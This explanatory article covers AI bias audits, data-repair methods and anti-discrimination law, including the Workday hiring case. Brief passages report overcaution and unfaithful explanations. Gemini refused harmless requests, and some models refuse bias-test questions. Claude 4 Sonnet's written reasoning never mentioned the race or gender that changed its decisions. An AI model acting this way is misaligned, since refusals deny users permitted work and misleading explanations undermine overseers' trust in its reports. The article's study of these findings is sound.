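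Small changes to the task made the bias appear or disappear. With the description of Meta's culture, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The gap disappeared when they reasoned first, but returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This last test used an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone.

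Deleting the phrases that praise diversity from Meta's description made little difference, so they can't be the whole reason the models favoured minorities. The instruction not to discriminate might have contributed, but it can't fully explain the bias either, because Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave no such instruction in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* and found a smaller bias in the same direction.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between 2023 and 2026 on about 6,000 real job advertisements. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, judged the two candidates differently in 1,396 pairs. It preferred the candidate with the White name in 953 and the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, in favour of White names.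 It also favoured men by 1.9 points.

| Model | Released | Gap by race | Gap by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | May 2023 | 2.1 points for White names | 1.9 points for men |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.6 points for Black names | for women or none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.0 points for Black names | for women or none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | none | none |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured White or male names. Nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, at 5.8 points in favour of women.

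Much of the disagreement between the audits therefore comes from differences in what they tested. The models Wilson and Caliskan tested produce similarity scores, while the usual post-training for chatbots shapes their written answers. GPT-3.5 writes answers, but it comes from an early period of post-training. Newer chatbots show the opposite bias or none, though a realistic prompt can reveal bias that a bare one doesn't.

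Gao and colleagues think that post-training first overcorrected and then improved. This is plausible, especially because the models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women. But the older end of their trend is based on one model, and they had no versions from before post-training to compare. GPT-5.4 mini shows that a model can avoid both biases in this test, though it may not do so with a longer and more realistic prompt.

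Comparing two names can also miss an effect that both names share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included CVs with no name. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate lower when the CV had a name, whether male or female, than when it had none, while one Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate higher when a name was present.

Reading a model's explanation is a weak safeguard against bias. Karvonen and Marks found 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender. Its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Removing names isn't enough to prevent bias, because the models also favoured candidates who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college.

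What did work was to change the model's internal activity while it read the CV. For each layer of the network, Karvonen and Marks found the direction u that best separates texts about Black and White people, and the midpoint b between the two groups along it. They then replaced the layer's activity v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. If texts about one group average 1 on this line and texts about the other average 3, every text is moved to 2, and the rest of the activity stays as it was. They did the same for gender. In the four open models they tried, this usually cut the gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. An employer who rents a closed model over the internet cannot do this, however, since it requires access to the model's internals.

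### Google's 2024 image generator

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot overcorrected in a way that was easier to notice than a three-point overcorrection in a hiring model. Users who asked for a German soldier in 1943 got pictures that included Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Requests for America's founding fathers, popes and Vikings produced similar results. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within weeks of the feature's launch, and restored the feature for some users that August.

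Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave two reasons for the failures of Gemini's image generator. Google had tuned it to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google did not publish enough detail to tell how much of the problem came from post-training and how much from instructions added to users' prompts.

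The aim was sensible, because image generators trained on web pictures tend to show doctors as White men even when the user asks only for "a doctor". The true proportions for such a request are at least debatable, and a varied set of pictures misleads nobody. But a request for a German soldier in 1943 specifies a time and place, so an accurate picture depends on who was there. The German army served a state that persecuted people for their supposed race. A picture of a Black man in its uniform hides that persecution, and many people found the pictures insulting to the groups they were meant to include.

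More diverse training pictures might not have prevented this. The model needed to distinguish requests that state or imply a person's origin from requests that leave it open. A correction applied to every prompt can't make that distinction, and neither can a model that always repeats the most common pattern in its data.

### When a low bias score is misleading

Developers often measure the success of post-training with standard bias tests. Models now refuse many of the test questions, so Hirota and colleagues gave them tasks unrelated to the user's attached portrait. The models wrote the stories described earlier, explained university-level terms and answered exam questions. Some explanations were more technical for some users than for others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, tended to give White users harder explanations of physics terms than it gave other users.

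A model's bias on one of these tasks barely predicted its bias on another (correlations between −0.11 and 0.21), so a developer who reports a low score on one test has shown little about the others. Safety training didn't guarantee a low score either. Google's Gemma 3, whose developers describe such training, was often more biased than open models whose developers mention none.

When an open model refuses to answer, researchers can still examine the probabilities it assigns to words. For *How Can You Tell if Your Large Language Model Could Be a Closet Antisemite?*, Dutta, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 hateful or stereotyped sentences and blanked out the group each one attacked. In the examples they report, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 would not fill in the blank. The researchers instead calculated how much the words of the sentence raised the probability of each group's name, by removing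 words in different combinations and averaging the change.

Gemma 2 strongly associated the hateful sentences with both Jews and Muslims, much more so than the earlier Gemma did. Llama 3 had the weakest associations of the five models. In four of the five, Jews were among the three groups most strongly associated with the sentences.

These scores show that the model retains the association even when it refuses to state it, but unlike the dialect and hiring tests, they don't show that the model would act on it. Anyone who knows the history of antisemitism can say which group the sentence "… control the world" usually attacks, and a model needs the same knowledge to recognise the slur and refuse to repeat it. Dutta and colleagues checked their method by confirming that the word "Holocaust" pointed to Jews, a link that reflects history rather than prejudice.

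Low scores in other languages mislead for a different reason. Auditors commonly translate an English test and compare the averages. Kumar (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, did this for ten open models and seven languages besides English, with 362 test items. Each item offers a stereotyped ending and its opposite. If a and b are the average log-probabilities per word piece that the model gives the two endings, the score is

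eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

so 0.5 means no preference and higher values mean a preference for the stereotype. The average was 0.536 in English and lower in every other language for every model, down to about 0.505 in Hindi and Swahili. Rewording the English items without translating them typically moved the average by only about 0.008, so the drop in those two languages was not just noise.

The models are not necessarily fairer in Hindi, because an average near 0.5 can come from strong preferences that cancel out. If a model scores 0.6 on each of four items in English, and 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 on their Hindi translations, the average falls from 0.6 to 0.5 even though every preference is stronger.

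Kumar found signs of something similar but milder. Scores were generally about as far from 0.5 in translation as in English, but different items scored far from 0.5. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. Poor translation explains some of the drop. For instance, the name "Ebony" became the wood, and 14 items lost the difference between their two endings in Swahili, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she". Yet the drop was nearly as large among the translations that an AI judge considered faithful. The Hindi scores are also not random, since they correlated at 0.84 with the scores after another model reworded the items in Hindi.

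The models may hold different stereotypes in Hindi than in English, or the translated sentences may no longer express the stereotypes in the American originals. Kumar's data can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a translated test mostly measures American stereotypes, so the low Hindi scores don't contradict BharatBBQ, which often found greater bias in Indian languages.

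## Repairing training data, and what the law requires

Developers use post-training to try to correct a model that has already learned a skew. They can also repair the data before training, at any step from recording its source to choosing the value that the model predicts. Each repair addresses a different fault, so a developer who picks the wrong one may spend a lot of money without helping anyone.

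### Documenting sources

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, in which the makers of a dataset answer standard questions about who collected the data and why, who is missing from it, who labelled it, and which uses it does not suit. Eun Seo Jo and Gebru argued in 2020 that developers could also learn from archivists, who often write down what they intend to collect before they start.

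A datasheet doesn't change the data, but it can stop somebody from using the data for the wrong purpose. A hospital that read "target: total spending" could have asked whether spending measures illness, though it would still have had to find the answer itself.

Developers now document their training data less thoroughly than they did a few years ago, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), a survey of 55 technical reports, most of which describe a language model and its training. An early wave of reports described the data in full. More recent ones follow the same templates but describe the data only in very general terms. The reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, don't mention any filtering of harmful text. The newest models in the survey date from 2024.

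### Choosing categories with the people described

Until 2024, United States federal standards classed people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as White. The government then added a separate category, which Arab American organisations had requested for decades. The old category could hide a model's high error rate for Middle Eastern people, because that rate would barely raise the average for everyone classed as White.

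Members of a group can point out a missing category like this, or a word they find insulting. They can also help choose the data. The makers of BLOOM, a multilingual language model from 2022, held events where language-technology communities listed websites worth including.

Consultation has limits. Members of a group disagree with one another, and the people who attend a workshop may not be typical. Nobody can ask people in old photographs, such as a soldier pictured in 1917, how they would describe themselves. Finer categories also leave fewer examples in each.

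Developers can also waste the consultation by combining labels badly. If five people label each text and the majority decides, the one annotator who recognises an insult to her own group is outvoted. Keeping all five labels preserves her objection, but somebody still has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Collecting missing examples

Before paying for more data, a developer can estimate how much it would help. Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag described a method in 2018. They trained a model on samples of increasing size, measured each group's error rate, and fitted a curve of the form

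e(n) = a · n^(−b) + c

where n is the number of examples and c is the error that would remain however many examples the developer added. With a = 2, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, a group's error is 30% at 100 examples, 20% at 400 and 15% at 1,600, and it never falls below 10%.

More examples reduce only the first term. The remainder, c, may be high because the recorded facts reveal little about this group, in which case the developer needs to record different facts about each person. It may also be high because the labels are unreliable. But if the labels are consistently prejudiced, the curve can look excellent, because the model gets better at predicting the prejudice.

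Collecting pictures with consent is possible, as Sony's FHIBE collection showed, but expensive. Generating artificial pictures is much cheaper, but if a generator was trained on few pictures of Somali homes, the ones it produces will reflect the same limited data and can't supply the missing information.

### What filters remove

Filtering means deleting unwanted material before training, as ImageNet's makers did with most of their categories of people. For web text, developers use three main kinds of filter:

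- A word list deletes any text that contains a listed word.
- A toxicity classifier is a small model that scores how hateful or obscene a text is, and the developer deletes texts with high scores.
- A quality filter compares each document with a respected source, such as Wikipedia, and deletes documents that differ too much from it.

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven filters on five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, each with about 103,000 English documents. A program found the names of people in the documents and looked up each person's gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people, built mainly from Wikipedia's sister project Wikidata. "Post-colonial" here means people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of mentions each filter removed.

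| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list, mostly sexual terms (Shutterstock) | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Word list, hate speech (Hatebase) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity classifier (Perspective) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Toxicity classifier (FastText) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Toxicity classifier (profanity-check) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
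| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Quality filter based on pages shared on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Under each of the five filters aimed at harmful text, a group of women lost the most. There is no such pattern for origin, because the Shutterstock list removed a smaller share of post-colonial people than of Western people of the same gender. The results therefore support Stranisci and Hardmeier on women but not on vulnerable groups in general.

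The effect on women is also small. By their counts, women made up 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and would make up about 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, the strictest of the five. The web pages mentioned men almost four times as often as women before any filtering. Losing some of the deleted text also does little harm, because the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was "pornographic actor".

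The choice of filter matters more than these averages suggest. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Frequent matches for the Hatebase list included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A filter that deletes every sentence containing "slave" will remove a historian's account of people who escaped as well as an enslaver's advertisement.

Quality filters are a poor substitute for filters that detect harmful text. The one based on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, and the one based on Reddit links kept 69% of them while deleting almost half of all the data.

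The study counted only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, so it missed general mentions such as "Muslim women" or "my gay brother". The researchers also did not train any models on the filtered text, so the effect on a model's behaviour is unknown.

Filters can remove much more of a group's own writing than of the text that mentions its famous members. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined C4, a widely used collection of web text that its makers had filtered with the same list of "bad words". They estimated that the list removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in White American English. A program guessed the dialects, so the figures are approximate, but the gap is large. The filtering also leaves models with fewer ordinary examples of a dialect they already treat unfavourably.

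A model can also need some offensive text in its training data. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that filtering out toxic material made models worse at recognising it, which is a problem for developers who use language models to detect abuse.

### A filter for old books

Filters designed for the modern web make different mistakes on old text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes work on Common Corpus, a very large collection of out-of-copyright text, mostly from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. An existing classifier gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters, and seemed too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". A word list would also have done badly, since in one set of historical newspapers "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal.

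The researchers built a new filter in three steps. First, people scored 15 passages from 0 to 3 on five scales: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A 0 means a passage may mention a stereotype but doesn't promote it, and a 3 means it openly promotes hatred or violence.

Next, they compared how three language models scored the passages. Claude 3 Haiku sometimes refused to give a score and often gave a 3 where people had not, while GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. Llama 3.1's scores agreed well with the human ones, so the researchers used it to score two million passages in nine languages. They then trained a smaller and cheaper classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of these passages. On every scale except violence, generally fewer than 5% of the passages scored above 0.

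Because old text is scarce, Arnett and colleagues propose keeping the mildly prejudiced passages the filter finds, with a warning attached, and replacing the worst ones with rewritten versions. For a general-purpose chatbot this seems better than deletion, which would also remove any other information in the passages. Rewriting would ruin a historical language model, because the model would learn that newspapers in 1880 were less prejudiced than they were.

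Fifteen passages are a weak basis for judging prejudice in nine languages over two centuries. The annotators also ignored slurs, to keep the filter from reacting to single words. That prevents the mistake with "bitch", but the filter may let through a passage that uses a slur as the ordinary name for a people, and a model would then learn the slur as the people's name.

### Reweighting

A developer who doesn't want to delete or add anything can make some examples count for more during training. The standard formula comes from a 2012 paper by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders. It compares how common each combination of group s and outcome y would be if the two were unrelated with how common it is in the data:

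w(s, y) = (share of examples in group s × share with outcome y) / (share with both s and y)

In this invented example, a company has records of 80 men and 20 women who applied for a job. It hired 40 of the men (50%) and 5 of the women (25%), or 45 of the 100 applicants in all.

| | Expected share | Observed share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Men, rejected | 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
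| Women, hired | 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.80 |
| Women, rejected | 0.20 × 0.55 = 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.73 |

During training, an error on a hired woman now counts twice as much as an error on a hired man. These weights make the hiring rate in the data 45% for both men and women without changing any records.

The method removes the overall link between group and outcome, but it doesn't identify which decisions were wrong. A well-qualified woman whom the company rejected is still an example of someone to reject, with slightly less weight. The model also has only five successful women to learn from, so one unusual career among them can skew what it learns. If the two groups really differ in the outcome, as when one group is sicker, equal weighted rates would hide a difference that the model ought to learn.

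Reweighting works best with fairly simple models. In 2019 Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that its effect on large neural networks often faded as training continued. A large network can eventually fit every training example, and once it makes no errors on them, the weight given to each error hardly matters.

### Changing the target

When the label measures the wrong thing, none of the repairs described so far will help. The developer has to choose a different label, as the researchers did when they replaced spending with illness in the health-care algorithm. This can be the most effective repair because it corrects every example at once.

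Training a model to predict a better quantity requires somebody to have measured that quantity. A company that wants to predict job performance instead of past hiring decisions has performance records only for the people it hired, so it can't find out how the women it rejected would have done. The records it has may be ratings by managers, who can be as prejudiced as recruiters.

### Bias that survives its removal

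Some repairs act on the embeddings that a model learns from its data. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found the direction g that best separates words such as "he" and "she", and removed each neutral word's position along it:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

Afterwards, "nurse" is exactly as close to "he" as to "she", as long as "he" and "she" differ only along g. An association test that compares these distances will no longer detect the bias.

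In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that most of the gender bias in word embeddings remained after the embeddings were corrected. They took the 500 words most associated with men in the original embeddings and the 500 most associated with women, then had a program sort the corrected embeddings of these words into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original male and female lists for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the correction.

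A made-up example with two numbers per word shows how this can happen.

| | Position along the gender direction | Position along another direction |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| receptionist | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| mechanic | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| engineer | 0.4 | −0.6 |

The correction sets the first column to zero. The second column still groups "nurse" with "receptionist" and "mechanic" with "engineer", so a hiring program can keep treating the two sets of jobs differently. The loan example had the same problem, where deleting the applicant's group left the district in the data.

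Gonen and Goldberg measured how words were arranged, not whether anyone was harmed. Removing a direction can still improve decisions, as Karvonen and Marks found when they did something similar inside models that screened CVs. Developers should therefore judge a repair by its effect on decisions, not by the measure they used to design it.

### Why audits need sensitive data

Comparing a model's decisions by ethnic group or reweighting its training data requires knowing each person's ethnicity. Yet many companies avoid recording it, partly because the law restricts doing so and partly because the records could harm the people they describe.

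The Netherlands' population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, which helped the German occupiers find Jews. The Swedish police register of Roma shows that a democracy can misuse such lists too. A company's records can also leak, or a manager can consult them when deciding whom to promote.

Auditors can estimate ethnicity instead. American researchers often do this from a person's surname and neighbourhood, using the share of people with that surname, and of people living in that area, who belong to each group. Wrong guesses distort the results. Take two groups of equal size, with loan approval rates of 70% and 50%, and a program that guesses the group correctly 80% of the time. Among people guessed to be in the first group, the approval rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%, and for the second it is 54%. The auditor would measure a gap of 12 percentage points, when the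 true gap is 20.

Non-random errors can also make a gap look too large. If a method guesses people's group from their neighbourhood, the minority members it identifies will mostly live in segregated areas, and they may receive worse treatment than members who live elsewhere. Estimating people's group also does little to protect privacy, because a file of guesses about their religion is sensitive even where the guesses are wrong.

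Asking people which group they belong to is more accurate and more respectful, provided they can refuse. An outside body can hold the answers and give the company only the error rates for each group. Somebody could still steal the answers, and people who refuse may differ from those who answer. But without this data, an employer can discriminate for years and not find out.

### The European Union's AI Act

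The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates data directly. Article 10 applies to the training data of "high-risk" systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. It does not apply to an ordinary photo app that mislabels people.

Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take suitable measures against them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. It must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system.

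Besides addressing missing examples, Article 10 requires developers to record where the data came from and how they labelled it, and to state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who used spending as a measure of illness would have to write that assumption down.

No developer has to comply yet. The duties for most high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, postponed them. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties were postponed mainly because the technical standards are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had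 published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The amendment also changed the rules on sensitive data. EU data protection law forbids processing information about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, with some exceptions. Article 10(5) of the original Act added an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to find and correct bias. The amendment replaces that paragraph with Article 4a, which keeps the exception and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of all other AI systems.

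The data must be strictly necessary, so nobody may use it if artificial or anonymised data would be enough. Whoever holds it must limit access, may not pass it to other parties, must delete it once they have corrected the bias, and must record why they needed it. The ban on passing it on may make independent audits harder, since an outside auditor is another party.

The extension is sensible, because an employer can introduce bias into a system that worked well when the developer tested it. But Article 4a only gives permission, and its second paragraph states that it creates no obligation to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk, so a company can still choose not to test its chatbot. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the regulation entered into force.

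Until the postponed duties begin, people in the EU must rely mainly on data protection law and the older directives against direct and indirect discrimination. Those directives apply whether or not a computer made the decision. They depend on a victim suspecting discrimination and complaining, while Article 10 is meant to make developers look for it beforehand.

### Proxies in British law

Britain's Equality Act 2010 makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, and the courts were considering proxies long before hiring algorithms existed. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled on the case of Peter James, a retired man who had to pay 75p to enter a council swimming pool that his wife could enter free. Both were 61. The council gave free entry to people of state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The judges held that this was direct sex discrimination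 because pension age depended entirely on sex, and that the council's aim of helping pensioners was no defence.

Few proxies in a trained model match a protected trait exactly. A postcode is only partly linked to ethnic origin, so using it would normally be assessed as indirect discrimination, which the organisation using it can try to justify. The Information Commissioner's Office warns about such proxies in its guidance on AI.

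A claimant doesn't have to explain how the proxy works. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants passed a promotion test at lower rates than others, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court ruled that the claimants only needed to show the disadvantage, not the reason for it. This matters for trained models because even the developer may be unable to say why one group gets lower scores.

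Public bodies must also consider equality before they act. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had broken this duty by using live face recognition without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the details of its training data confidential. The judges held that the police could not assume the software was fair, though they did not find that it was biased. The Equality and Human Rights Commission advises public bodies to assess how an AI system could affect different groups before using it, and to keep monitoring it afterwards.

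In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations process information on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, as long as they don't use it to make decisions about particular people.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact is the US term for roughly what Europeans call indirect discrimination. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A North Carolina power company had required a high-school diploma and test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than White applicants, and the company couldn't show that they were related to the work. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without proof that the company had meant to discriminate. Congress wrote the principle into employment law in 1991.

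On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on disparate impact. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the order directed the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace discrimination complaints, to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. The EEOC told its staff to close disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December 2025, the Justice Department repealed its rules against disparate impact in programmes that receive federal money.

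An executive order can't repeal an act of Congress, so job applicants can still sue employers. The retreat matters more for federally funded programmes, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact by race under the law that covers them. That left enforcement to the government.

Several states have moved the other way. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and specifically from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, also cover proxies. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

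New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools every year. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate, so if a tool selects 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.6. The audit covers sex and ethnicity but not age. The employer must publish the ratios but may keep using the tool however low they are.

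### Mobley v. Workday

Age is the main issue in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), the most important American lawsuit over AI in hiring. Workday, the defendant, makes software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 and received only rejections. He alleges that one rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and that Workday's screening tools learned from biased training data.

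Workday argued that discrimination law covers employers, not software vendors. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin disagreed. She reasoned that employers can't escape liability by handing their hiring to someone else, and that federal law also covers employers' agents, so Mobley could argue that Workday was an agent. She let the disparate-impact claims go ahead but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, the case would have ended, at least as Mobley had presented it.

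In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants over 40 to join the case, reasoning that all their claims depended on the same question, whether Workday's system disadvantages older people. HR Dive reports that she later rejected Workday's argument that the federal law on age discrimination doesn't protect job applicants, but dismissed one applicant's disability claim. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, in June 2026 she let claims under California law proceed, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in California. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on age.

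More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored applications from most of these people, and that the employers made the decisions. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on the features and nearly 500 that had not.

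That last argument is weaker than it sounds. Most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply, so the same outcomes will occur with or without AI. The relevant comparison is whether older applicants were rejected at a higher rate, relative to younger ones, where the features were on than where they were off. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age at all, because the data Workday handed over contains no ages. The outcome of an age discrimination lawsuit by 15,000 people may therefore depend on the lack of one sensitive piece of data. The judge has not ruled on any of these arguments, and the hearing is set for 9 March 2027.

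### Liability without intent

The main objection to disparate-impact law, stated in the executive order of 2025, is that such liability "all but requires individuals and businesses to consider race", because an employer who fears a lawsuit will quietly balance its numbers by race. In 2003, for example, the city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam and threw out the results when hardly any Black candidates scored high enough for promotion. White and Hispanic firefighters with passing scores sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against them.

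Critics add that a gap can reflect differences the employer did nothing to create, such as unequal schooling, and that a company which checks many groups and jobs will find some gaps by chance. Defending a test in court is also expensive, so a small firm may drop a useful one.

The argument for liability without intent is that most harmful models would otherwise be lawful. A model has no motives, its developer may have meant well, and an applicant who gets an automatic rejection can't see the training data. The company that built or bought the system is much better placed to test it, but has little reason to do so if ignorance is a complete defence. The law still allows some gaps in outcomes between groups, since an employer can keep a rule that the job requires.

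The second argument seems stronger for trained models. A company can rerun a model's decision thousands of times in an afternoon, changing only the applicant's name, which it can't do with a manager's decision. If it finds a gap between groups, it often has better options than a quota. It can change what the model predicts or drop an input that adds little to its accuracy, and neither requires treating applicants differently because of race.

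The objection does apply to some repairs. Since 1991, American employment law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cutoffs according to race or sex. Setting a separate threshold for each group, which Chouldechova suggested for risk scores, would probably break that rule in hiring. Reweighting is harder to classify because it uses group membership only during training, and the finished model applies the same rule to everybody. American courts have not settled whether that is lawful, so an employer could be sued for leaving a gap alone or for the method it used to close it.
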